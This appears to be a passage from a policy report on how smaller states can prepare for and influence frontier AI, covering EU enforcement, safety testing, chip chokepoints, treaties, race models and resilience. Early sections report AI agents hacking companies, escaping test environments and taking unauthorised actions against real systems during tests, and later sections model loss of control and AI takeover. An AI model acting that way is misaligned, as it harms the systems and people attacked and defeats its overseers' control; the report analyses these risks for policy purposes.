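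Accidents were the first serious test of these rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 30 July Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. The Commission could not yet fine them, so the Act may already have had some effect, though the companies might have briefed the regulator for so many of their customers anyway.

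In October the European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission acted on the advice of its scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

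The AI Act may not give the Commission authority over these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall under this exemption. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That is a bold reading, because a company that loses control of a model has not obviously put it on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This looks easier to defend for a model that a company later sold in Europe, since an escape during testing is evidence about that model's risks. If the courts reject both arguments, the AI Act will not cover some of the most dangerous work developers do.

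### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Few other governments have tried to set binding rules for developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 countries, including Kenya, Peru, Britain and Japan. None was home to a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The researchers chose countries from different regions whose languages they could read, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

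In June and July 2026, researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for rules on general-purpose AI. They sorted the rules into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found no rule in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had checked. They left out defence and national security, where governments often keep rules secret.

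The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and two of those applied to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, although according to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. No developer outside the EU had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

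Of 127 prohibitions, 90 targeted what people do with AI and only 24 targeted what the system can do. An authority can test for a dangerous ability before a company releases a model, but it can usually punish a forbidden use only afterwards.

Written rules can be a poor guide to practice. Japan has no binding law of this kind, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study's framework also came partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Still, the study suggests that most non-frontier states have not tried to regulate developers, rather than tried and failed. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose duties on developers, but none had passed.

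Schwab and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction had a body that combined incident reports from different developers, so a failure that appeared in several models at once might go unnoticed. A small country could help fill this gap by collecting such reports. It would not need authority over any laboratory, though companies would have to be willing to send their reports.

### Independent testing and safety research

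Governments can also gain influence by doing work that developers find useful. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over Anthropic or OpenAI and tests the models they choose to submit. The companies have reason to cooperate, because the institute may find a weakness before criminals do. Britain gives the institute roughly eight times the budget of its US equivalent, which gets about $10 million a year, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

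However, a company can ignore test results or withhold a model. Schwab and colleagues report that outside evaluators get inconsistent access and often have only days to work. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten test runs.

Finding a problem does not mean that anyone can fix it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told the prime minister in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a reason for other countries to fund safety research themselves. If a laboratory in Zurich or Montreal finds a better technique, it can publish it, and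 developers elsewhere can adopt it without their governments conceding anything.

Testers could also help rivals trust each other. The United States and China cannot easily check one another's AI. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that this gives technically capable countries with ties to both powers, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, an opening to certify and audit systems. Both powers would have to want an outside auditor, and at present they do not appear to.

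Sweden helped prepare for a nuclear test ban after giving up its own nuclear weapons programme. In 1976 it persuaded other countries to set up a group of scientists to study how seismometers could detect nuclear tests. Their work helped shape the monitoring network of the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty is still not in force, but the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### Chokepoints as pressure

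The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could go further and make supplies for chip production conditional on safer AI development. This would be harder than bargaining for access, because the United States can grant access by adding names to a list, but it would risk its lead over China if it slowed its developers down.

An embargo on ASML's most advanced machines would also mainly hurt the United States, because American and Taiwanese chip makers would lose access to them, while China already cannot buy them. The United States would be unlikely to slow its AI development in response unless China did too.

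*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these three countries could delay AI programmes but not stop them, because the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A delay might still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Otherwise, the Netherlands would have sacrificed its most important technology company to postpone the same result.

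### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants G20 leaders to adopt it when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
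- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact, unlike the Finnish president's appeal in September, would involve the governments that can give orders to most frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. AP reported that Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a priority, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on nothing significant, according to Gideon Rachman in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

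Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit, and part of the plan will move faster. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These standards may matter more than the compact, because companies could adopt them even if the US government signed nothing.

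A smaller group of countries could also start working together without the superpowers. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers gain influence by forming partnerships around complementary strengths. For example, Britain could contribute testing, and the EU could contribute its power to demand documents.

Negotiators who want outright bans will have little national law to copy. In September 2025 a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. In their sample, Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on AI helping with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive hacking ability. None of the prohibitions in the sample set a capability threshold.

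### Leicht's case against influence

Leicht argued in February 2026 that non-frontier states should stop trying to steer AI development. He thinks the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are better than the rest of the law, and he calls the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice an effective tool. But he expects enforcement to fail as soon as it seriously burdens developers, because they can ask the US government for help. He also doubts that Europe learns much more from its rules than it would have learned anyway from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. He sees no way that an American government would accept a treaty that let other countries decide what it does about AI.

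Leicht expects this kind of influence to weaken further. He says a law that uses market access to change behaviour abroad works best the first time, when officials can write it quietly and companies adapt before opposition forms, as with the EU's data protection law. AI now has presidents' attention, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect American technology companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome such rules either.

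Leicht's last point is that trying to influence how AI is built from outside the frontier has downsides. Americans who want safer AI have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. In other countries, experts who ask a government to use its scarce leverage on a global cause lose credibility on national questions. Leicht thinks these experts would achieve more by helping with cyber defence or economic strategy.

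Events since February support him only in part. The EU has obtained information from both companies, but it has not fined either, and no one has shown that it made them change a model. Formal proceedings would test his prediction well. Trump may well intervene, since he has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Public attention can help the opponents of a rule, but after an accident it can also make a government more willing to accept limits. Governments agreed on the nuclear accident convention soon after Chernobyl, when public attention was high. They agreed partly because the convention required the Soviet Union only to give warning. A duty to report AI accidents would similarly require much less of the United States than a limit on development would.

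The risks also depend on the method. A Dutch threat to stop supplying chipmaking machines would likely bring retaliation, whereas Britain tests American models at the developers' invitation. Leicht's argument is therefore strong against threats, fairly strong against binding rules, and weak against voluntary testing.

Even if he is right about all of them, resilience, income and access would still be reasons to plan. He also thinks middle powers might regain some influence over development if they first became stronger. The joint frontier model he later proposed in his interview with Reed would be one way to do that.

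### The race to superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from a similar view of how weak these countries are. They assume that governments fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI and that AI systems learn to do most AI research themselves. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, and its lead would grow until it could overpower every other country. They call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Because the superpowers expect this, each races to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work.

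They expect the race to end in one of three ways. One superpower may dominate the world permanently. A rival that sees it is losing may attack first and start a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes much the same danger and adds that an AI beyond human control might become the dominant power in the international order.

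A weaker country may side with one superpower, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call the Vassal's Wager. It succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and afterwards respects its ally's independence although nothing forces it to. If, for illustration, these conditions had probabilities of 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance of success would be about 22%.

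A neutral country's odds are also poor, because war or loss of control would ruin it too. If whichever power won had a 30% chance of respecting a neutral country, neutrality would turn out well about 19% of the time, which makes the bet slightly better than staying neutral. The bet could become worse if alliances sped up the race and so raised the risk of war or loss of control for everyone.

Some countries have got good terms from a patron. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to get access to advanced American models. In the world Amadori and colleagues describe, such a bargain would last only as long as the United States needed Emirati money and energy.

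### Assumptions that carry the model

The prediction that the leader pulls away depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. In a simple model, an AI's ability *A* improves at a rate of *k* × *A*^*φ*. If *φ* is above 1, the leader's relative advantage grows. If it is 1, the advantage stays the same, and if it is below 1, the follower catches up. For example, a leader might start out four times as capable as its rival. By the time the leader's ability has grown fivefold, it would be 16 times as capable as the rival if *φ* is 2, but only about 1.7 times if *φ* is 0.5. Nobody knows the true value of *φ* for automated research. A follower that steals or copies methods will also do better than the model implies.

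A country with a lead in software would also have to turn it into military power, which would probably take factories, robots and a way to counter other countries' nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues think that nuclear-armed middle powers could not reliably deter a race, because the point at which they would strike would be unclear and the threat would be all or nothing. Forethought is more hopeful and advises countries with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to strike back after an attack, because that ability gives them bargaining power.

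The superpowers might also decide not to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that some people see AI development as a winner-take-all contest, while others see an ordinary technological rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a superpower's interest if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating.

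Much depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about losing control of AI. Britain or Singapore could influence those beliefs without making threats, by producing convincing evidence about how AI systems behave. The same evidence might also show the leaders how powerful the technology is and make them race harder.

Amadori and colleagues think that middle powers should instead form a coalition to prevent superintelligence. It would restrict trade in AI with countries outside it, and move on to sanctions and economic isolation if dangerous research continued. In extreme cases, its members could treat such research as grounds for self-defence. The coalition would start once its members had 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population, which the EU and India could reach together.

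Leicht praises this proposal for being honest about what prevention would take, but he considers it politically impossible. It offers no way to back out once it begins, and every member could gain a lot by defecting. It might also start the war it aims to prevent. The model shows why preventing superintelligence would be valuable, but it does not show that a coalition of weaker countries could do it.

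Forethought suggests a middle course between prevention and surrender, in which weaker countries keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to insist that any superintelligence refuse to crush them. It would be hard to check that a developer had built the system that way, and the countries with the best testers would be best placed to try.

### If no plan can matter

Fatalists accept the race model and expect prevention to fail, but they would have to be certain that a country like Portugal can't affect its future to conclude that it may as well do nothing. The hospital programme from the start of the report breaks even at a 2.5% chance of a serious attack. If there is a 50% chance that Portugal can't affect its future and the programme achieves nothing, the programme breaks even at a 5% chance of an attack in the other half of cases. That makes it harder to justify,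 but it could still be worth funding.

If a superpower or a superintelligence is going to take everything, the money Portugal saves by not planning for AI will not be worth much in the long run either. It would still pay for some good things in the meantime, such as nurses. But planning could also matter in the years before any takeover, since a cyberattack in 2027 would harm patients whatever happens in 2035.

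Amadori and colleagues warn that even if progress stops short of automated AI research, AI could bring new weapons that weaken nuclear deterrence, mass unemployment that concentrates power, and personalised propaganda on a huge scale. They think democracies are especially vulnerable to manipulation, and that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies. Better cyber defence, a reliable fallback model and a tax system that can cope with lost wages would all help with these risks, while preventing superintelligence would do little to reduce them.

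But a government should not count on such a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Institute remained highly uncertain about the pace, which is a good reason to choose a plan that makes sense with or without automated research.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Preventing superintelligence looks more feasible if the superpowers do it themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about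 six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict some AI research. Without those restrictions, the computing needed to reach a given ability would keep falling about threefold a year, and a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be trained within the limit in roughly two years.

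At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might face sanctions if they refused to join. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members could settle disputes, propose amendments and withdraw in an orderly way. The treaty also acknowledges a right to attack, as a last resort, facilities that are developing superintelligence.

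Most non-frontier states would therefore have to obey rules controlled by two other countries. Mistral would probably have to stop training new large models, and France would have no vote on when the company could resume. But non-frontier states have little control now, and the treaty would protect them from a race they can't win. A government that feared superintelligence would have good reason to accept unequal membership.

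Countries in the chip supply chain would have a stronger position. MIRI argues that a halt could work without every country if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. That makes the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan close to indispensable to the coalition, and they could ask for seats on the council before agreeing to help. Their control over parts of the chip supply chain would probably give them more influence in supporting a halt than in threatening Washington, because the superpowers would want them to use it.

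No such treaty is close. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a milder American proposal, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown so that superintelligence took perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. This proposal also depends on a decision by two governments.

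Countries outside the frontier can still help start international agreements on AI. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any, began asking the United Nations to stop their spread. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and in 1968 Ireland was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had written most of the treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

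## The case against a separate national plan

Sceptics suspect that national AI plans will be of as little use as *Bás Beatha*, a booklet the Irish government sent to every household in 1965 on how to survive the fallout from a war between other countries. Few of them deny that AI matters. Some expect ordinary ministries to cope with it or a richer country to do the work, and others would rather spend the money on fighting malaria.

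### AI at the pace of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the best-known case for relying on ordinary policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still be important. They argue that AI will change the economy slowly. A better language model has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, and the product has little effect until people reorganise their work around it. They expect the whole process to take decades.

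Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. AI showed signs of a similar delay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

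Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government will see most changes coming and can handle them with its existing ministries. A course at Aalborg University applies this to Denmark, which could then rely more on adapting current rules. The view belongs to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. The French and Canadian job figures fit this view fairly well so far, because neither study found a large fall in total employment.

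Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the best reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They explain that their argument about slow adoption concerned jobs and growth, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The harm from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well the defenders have prepared. Slow institutions therefore add to the danger, because a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need a year to approve it for its own defence.

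They also think that automated searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. That is true only if defenders can keep up with the repairs, and some of the maintainers Anthropic alerted to flaws could not.

The normal-technology view therefore supports a certain kind of preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies such as early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote that there was work to do on catastrophic risks but "we're on track". By November 2026 that confidence had faded. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, say that institutions need serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

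Other critics dispute the forecast. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so slow institutions are a reason to start early. Slow adoption also does not help a country that suddenly loses access, and the American order of June 2026 took effect within hours.

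*AI as Normal Technology* also raises an objection that is harder for planners to answer. Nobody can work out whether a measure breaks even without a probability for the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has one for AI. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the deck, but there is no past record or precise model for AI risk, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more.

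This objection is fair to raise against any budget that rests on a guessed probability of human extinction, but it has less force against spending to protect hospital computers, which criminals have been attacking for years. In May 2021 ransomware disabled much of the Irish health service's network, and the service needed about four months to restore it. A government can start from the record of such attacks and ask how much AI changes the risk.

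### Forecasts from people who sell AI

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the officials who negotiated the current EU budget had not expected AI to come close to human reasoning until about 2050, but that the Commission now expected it in 2026 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom-of-information request to find out where the forecast came from. The Commission's sources were statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, as Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. In November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen in an open letter to withdraw the remark, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A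 week later, more than 200 had signed.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, two researchers who campaigned for the letter, give figures for the spending and electricity use they attribute to hype. The Commission expected to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI project, which runs on cloud contracts that had cost nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These figures overstate the effect of hype, because part of the cloud spending came before ChatGPT existed and data centres have many uses besides AI. But the underlying complaint is sound, because an official who believes companies' claims that human-level AI is a year away will probably buy too much from them.

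Companies can profit from fear of AI as well as from excitement about it. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down together, which would require an exemption from American competition law. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects in *Slippery slop* that this would let the companies police themselves. She compares it to Meta's efforts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to avoid government scrutiny. She would start with existing laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Ramos welcomes Amodei's appeal in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, but doesn't want companies that profit from AI to be the only judges of its risks.

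Von der Leyen's speech looks better in context. She was complaining that the EU had allocated 90% of its budget in advance and kept less than 4% flexible, and she mentioned AI to show that nobody can foresee what a seven-year budget will have to pay for. Her forecast was badly sourced, but she was using it to argue against depending on forecasts. A Commission spokesperson made the same defence when the letter appeared, telling RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

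The forecast has also held up better in mathematics than its sources gave reason to expect. In June 2026 more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Four months later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The forecast looks worse for open-ended work. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Since people selling AI can be right about it and independent experts can be too sceptical, a claim about AI needs testing whoever makes it.

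Testing is a form of planning, and a government that distrusts Amodei and Altman needs its own testers, or access to Britain's, more than one that believes them. The hype objection doesn't apply to spending on testing, and it barely applies to replacing old hospital servers, from which OpenAI gains nothing. It is a strong argument against subsidies for data centres, "AI first" rules for public offices, and national models whose main justification is that AGI is close.

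Poorly sourced claims also spread. The Centre for Future Generations quotes von der Leyen's remark at the start of its study on AGI to show what senior officials now believe. A hurried reader might mistake the remark for evidence about AI, though the study doesn't use it that way. The study also reports the view, which many critics of AI hype overlook, that AGI could still arrive after an AI bubble bursts, much as the internet changed society after the crash of 2000.

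### When others will do the work

Whether a small country is lazy or sensible to let others handle AI risk depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He imagined a low island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a stretch of coast and decides how high to build the dike along it. Flood protection there is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in over the lowest dike and everyone is only as safe as the least careful citizen makes them.

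With a best-shot good, the best contribution decides the outcome. If several missile batteries defend a city against one incoming missile, for example, a single hit is enough. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, like sandbags on a shared wall.

Hirshleifer showed that people neglect best-shot goods, such as missile defence, the most, because each person can hope that somebody else will shoot the missile down. They neglect weakest-link goods much less, because anyone who skimps on their part of a dike is flooded along with the neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern.

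Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Suppose party *i* gains *vᵢ* if a system stays secure and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort *xᵢ*. It then chooses its effort to maximise

*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢ* × *xᵢ*

where *P* is the probability that the system stays secure and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. If *F* is the sum or the maximum, the party with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the others free-ride. If *F* is the minimum, the party with the lowest ratio decides how safe everyone is.

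Real measures fall on different sides of this line:

| Measure | What decides the result | Can a small state leave it to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a way to make models safe | Best effort | Yes, if the inventor shares it |
| Getting every developer to use it | Weakest effort | It has to, unless it can influence developers |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest effort among suppliers | Not if it has a supplier of its own |
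| Finding flaws in widely used software | Sum of efforts | Mostly |
| Patching a national network | Weakest effort within the country | No |

If a laboratory in Montreal or San Francisco discovers how to make a model reliably safe, Portugal benefits without having paid for the research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that the great powers, acting in their own interest, might supply much of what is needed whatever other countries contribute. They warn that competition between those powers could undo part of the benefit. A safety discovery also does little good if one careless developer ignores it, and Portugal can't prevent that by itself.

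DNA screening depends even more on the least careful supplier. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, but a customer refused by one company can try another. In an authorised test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Suppose 50 countries have such companies and each country has an independent 98% chance of enforcing good screening. The chance that all 50 do so is about 36%. Only Denmark can regulate a supplier in Denmark, so it needs to do so. A country without any suppliers can skip the domestic law and work on an international standard instead.

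Software patches are the clearest case where relying on others fails. The volunteers who maintain PHP wrote the October 2026 patches for users worldwide, but they could not install them on Dutch government servers.

Varian's result also shows where a government should spend money at home. Suppose that with *x* units of effort a system stays secure with probability 1 − e^(−*x*). Each organisation then stops adding effort when the probability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *v* is the value of a secure network to that organisation. A large hospital with *v* = 100*c* would aim for 99%, while a small clinic with *v* = 5*c* would stop at 80%. If they share a network and attackers can enter through either, both get 80%. To reach 99%, each would have to add about three units of effort, six in all. The hospital alone would gain a benefit worth the cost of 19 units,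 so it should pay the clinic to improve its security, or the health ministry should arrange it.

Hirshleifer is optimistic because people have little reason to shirk on a weakest-link good, but this example also shows that the party that matters most may be too poor to do its share or have too little to lose. Varian finds that when costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

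A country can only free-ride on something its owner can't withhold. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that its owner can exclude people from using. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks as an example. Early access to Mythos Preview and the head start it gave in repairing software were also club goods. A government that left cyber defence to the United States would have depended on being invited to share them.

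### Budgets and officials in poor countries

Malawi has about 21 million people. If its government spends around $10 a person each year on health from its own revenue, which is typical of a low-income country, the total is about $210 million. Britain's AI Security Institute costs roughly $80 million a year. The same budget in Malawi would equal more than a third of that health spending, and it would pay for testing models that Malawi doesn't build.

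Even a much smaller effort, with three officials who cost $20,000 a year each, would take $60,000 a year. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that good malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about twelve people a year. Governments don't move money between budgets that easily, but anyone who recommends an AI unit to Malawi ought to think it would do at least as much good.

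Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. If the whole Malawian government had 20 people who could investigate a cyberattack, assigning three of them to write an AI strategy and attend summits would reduce its capacity to respond to attacks by 15%.

Scholars with roots in poorer countries have often worried about dependence and development rather than rogue AI. Birhane, who comes from Ethiopia, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported AI is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy likewise puts development first. Blomquist, Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project and their colleagues warn that safety requirements could hinder the use of AI to reduce poverty, and note that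 some countries are still struggling to build the basic infrastructure that AI needs. A safety rule that makes a cheap diagnostic tool unaffordable in a rural clinic could cause more deaths than it prevents.

Supporters of planning have to concede most of these arguments. Malawi is also less exposed for now, because fewer of its services run on computers. According to Check Point, the PHP flaws affected a much smaller share of organisations in Africa than in Europe.

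But a country with low exposure still has some risk. In February 2024 Malawi stopped issuing passports after what its president described as a ransom attack by hackers. The affected system was a single government database, and Malawians who needed to go abroad to work or study had no alternative to it. Poor countries often put new public services straight onto shared digital systems, which saves money but means that one failure can stop a service everywhere.

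The useful response costs little and needs no AI strategy. The immigration department can keep an offline copy of its database and practise restoring it. The cyber team can subscribe to foreign warnings about software flaws. Malawi could join a regional centre for everything else. If fifteen countries shared a team of 30 people, at a yearly cost of $40,000 per person, each country would pay $80,000 a year.

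Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for this when weak defences in one country put others at risk. An unreported outbreak in Malawi can reach Britain, and a criminal can use a badly defended server in Lilongwe to attack one in Leeds. When the benefit stays within Malawi, as it mostly does with passports, donors have to act from generosity, and they should ask whether the people they want to help would prefer other aid, such as malaria nets.

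### Backups don't depend on who attacked

One argument against a separate plan is that a government that prepares seriously for ordinary emergencies has already made most of the preparations it needs for AI. A hospital with tested backups can recover from ransomware whether a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent installed it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. They think it would be highly counterproductive to rename old risks as AI risks and then favour measures that deal only with AI.

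One way to test the claim is to ask whether a government would want a given measure if frontier AI did not exist. It would certainly want offline backups, disease surveillance, unemployment insurance and a power grid that operators can restart after a complete blackout. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog essay, describes a framework by Bernardi and colleagues that divides responses to AI into avoiding harm, defending against it and remedying it afterwards. Its remedies include being able to restart the grid and being ready to rerun an election after a deepfake has misled voters. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024 over online manipulation, so a country may need to be ready for a rerun with or without advanced AI.

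A shorter list of measures makes sense only because of frontier AI:

- someone who knows what the newest models can do and can warn other agencies
- an agreement on access to the models that defenders need, and a fallback if it fails
- a legal answer to who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a company on its own
- a contact at each large developer who will answer at night.

General emergency plans leave out these tasks, and none requires much money. A small team inside an existing cyber agency could handle most of them.

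AI also raises the standard that general measures have to meet. A rule that public offices must install urgent patches within 30 days may once have been adequate, but it no longer is if researchers with AI can build working attacks on a new flaw within hours, as Wiz did with PHP. Offices still need to install patches, and the emergency plan may already say so, but somebody has to notice that its deadline is out of date.

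Failures may also happen at the same time more often. Suppose ten hospitals share an emergency team that can help two of them at once. If each has a 5% chance of a serious attack in a year, the team will get one call every two years on average, and that capacity will usually be enough. If all ten use the same AI service and an attacker misdirects it, they will all need help at once, and eight will get none. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a weakness in one widely used model could expose every application built on it, and they compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

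General resilience covers most of what a country needs, but only if the country has it. The Irish health service was still running tens of thousands of computers on an outdated version of Windows when it suffered a cyberattack in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because they find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes across society. Officials who respond to a proposal for AI planning by citing existing emergency plans should be able to say when those plans were last tested.

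### Does preparing for harm weaken prevention?

People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic also object that if governments promise to absorb the harm, voters may stop asking anyone to prevent it, and developers may take more risks. Insurers call this moral hazard. A driver with full cover, for example, may drive less carefully.

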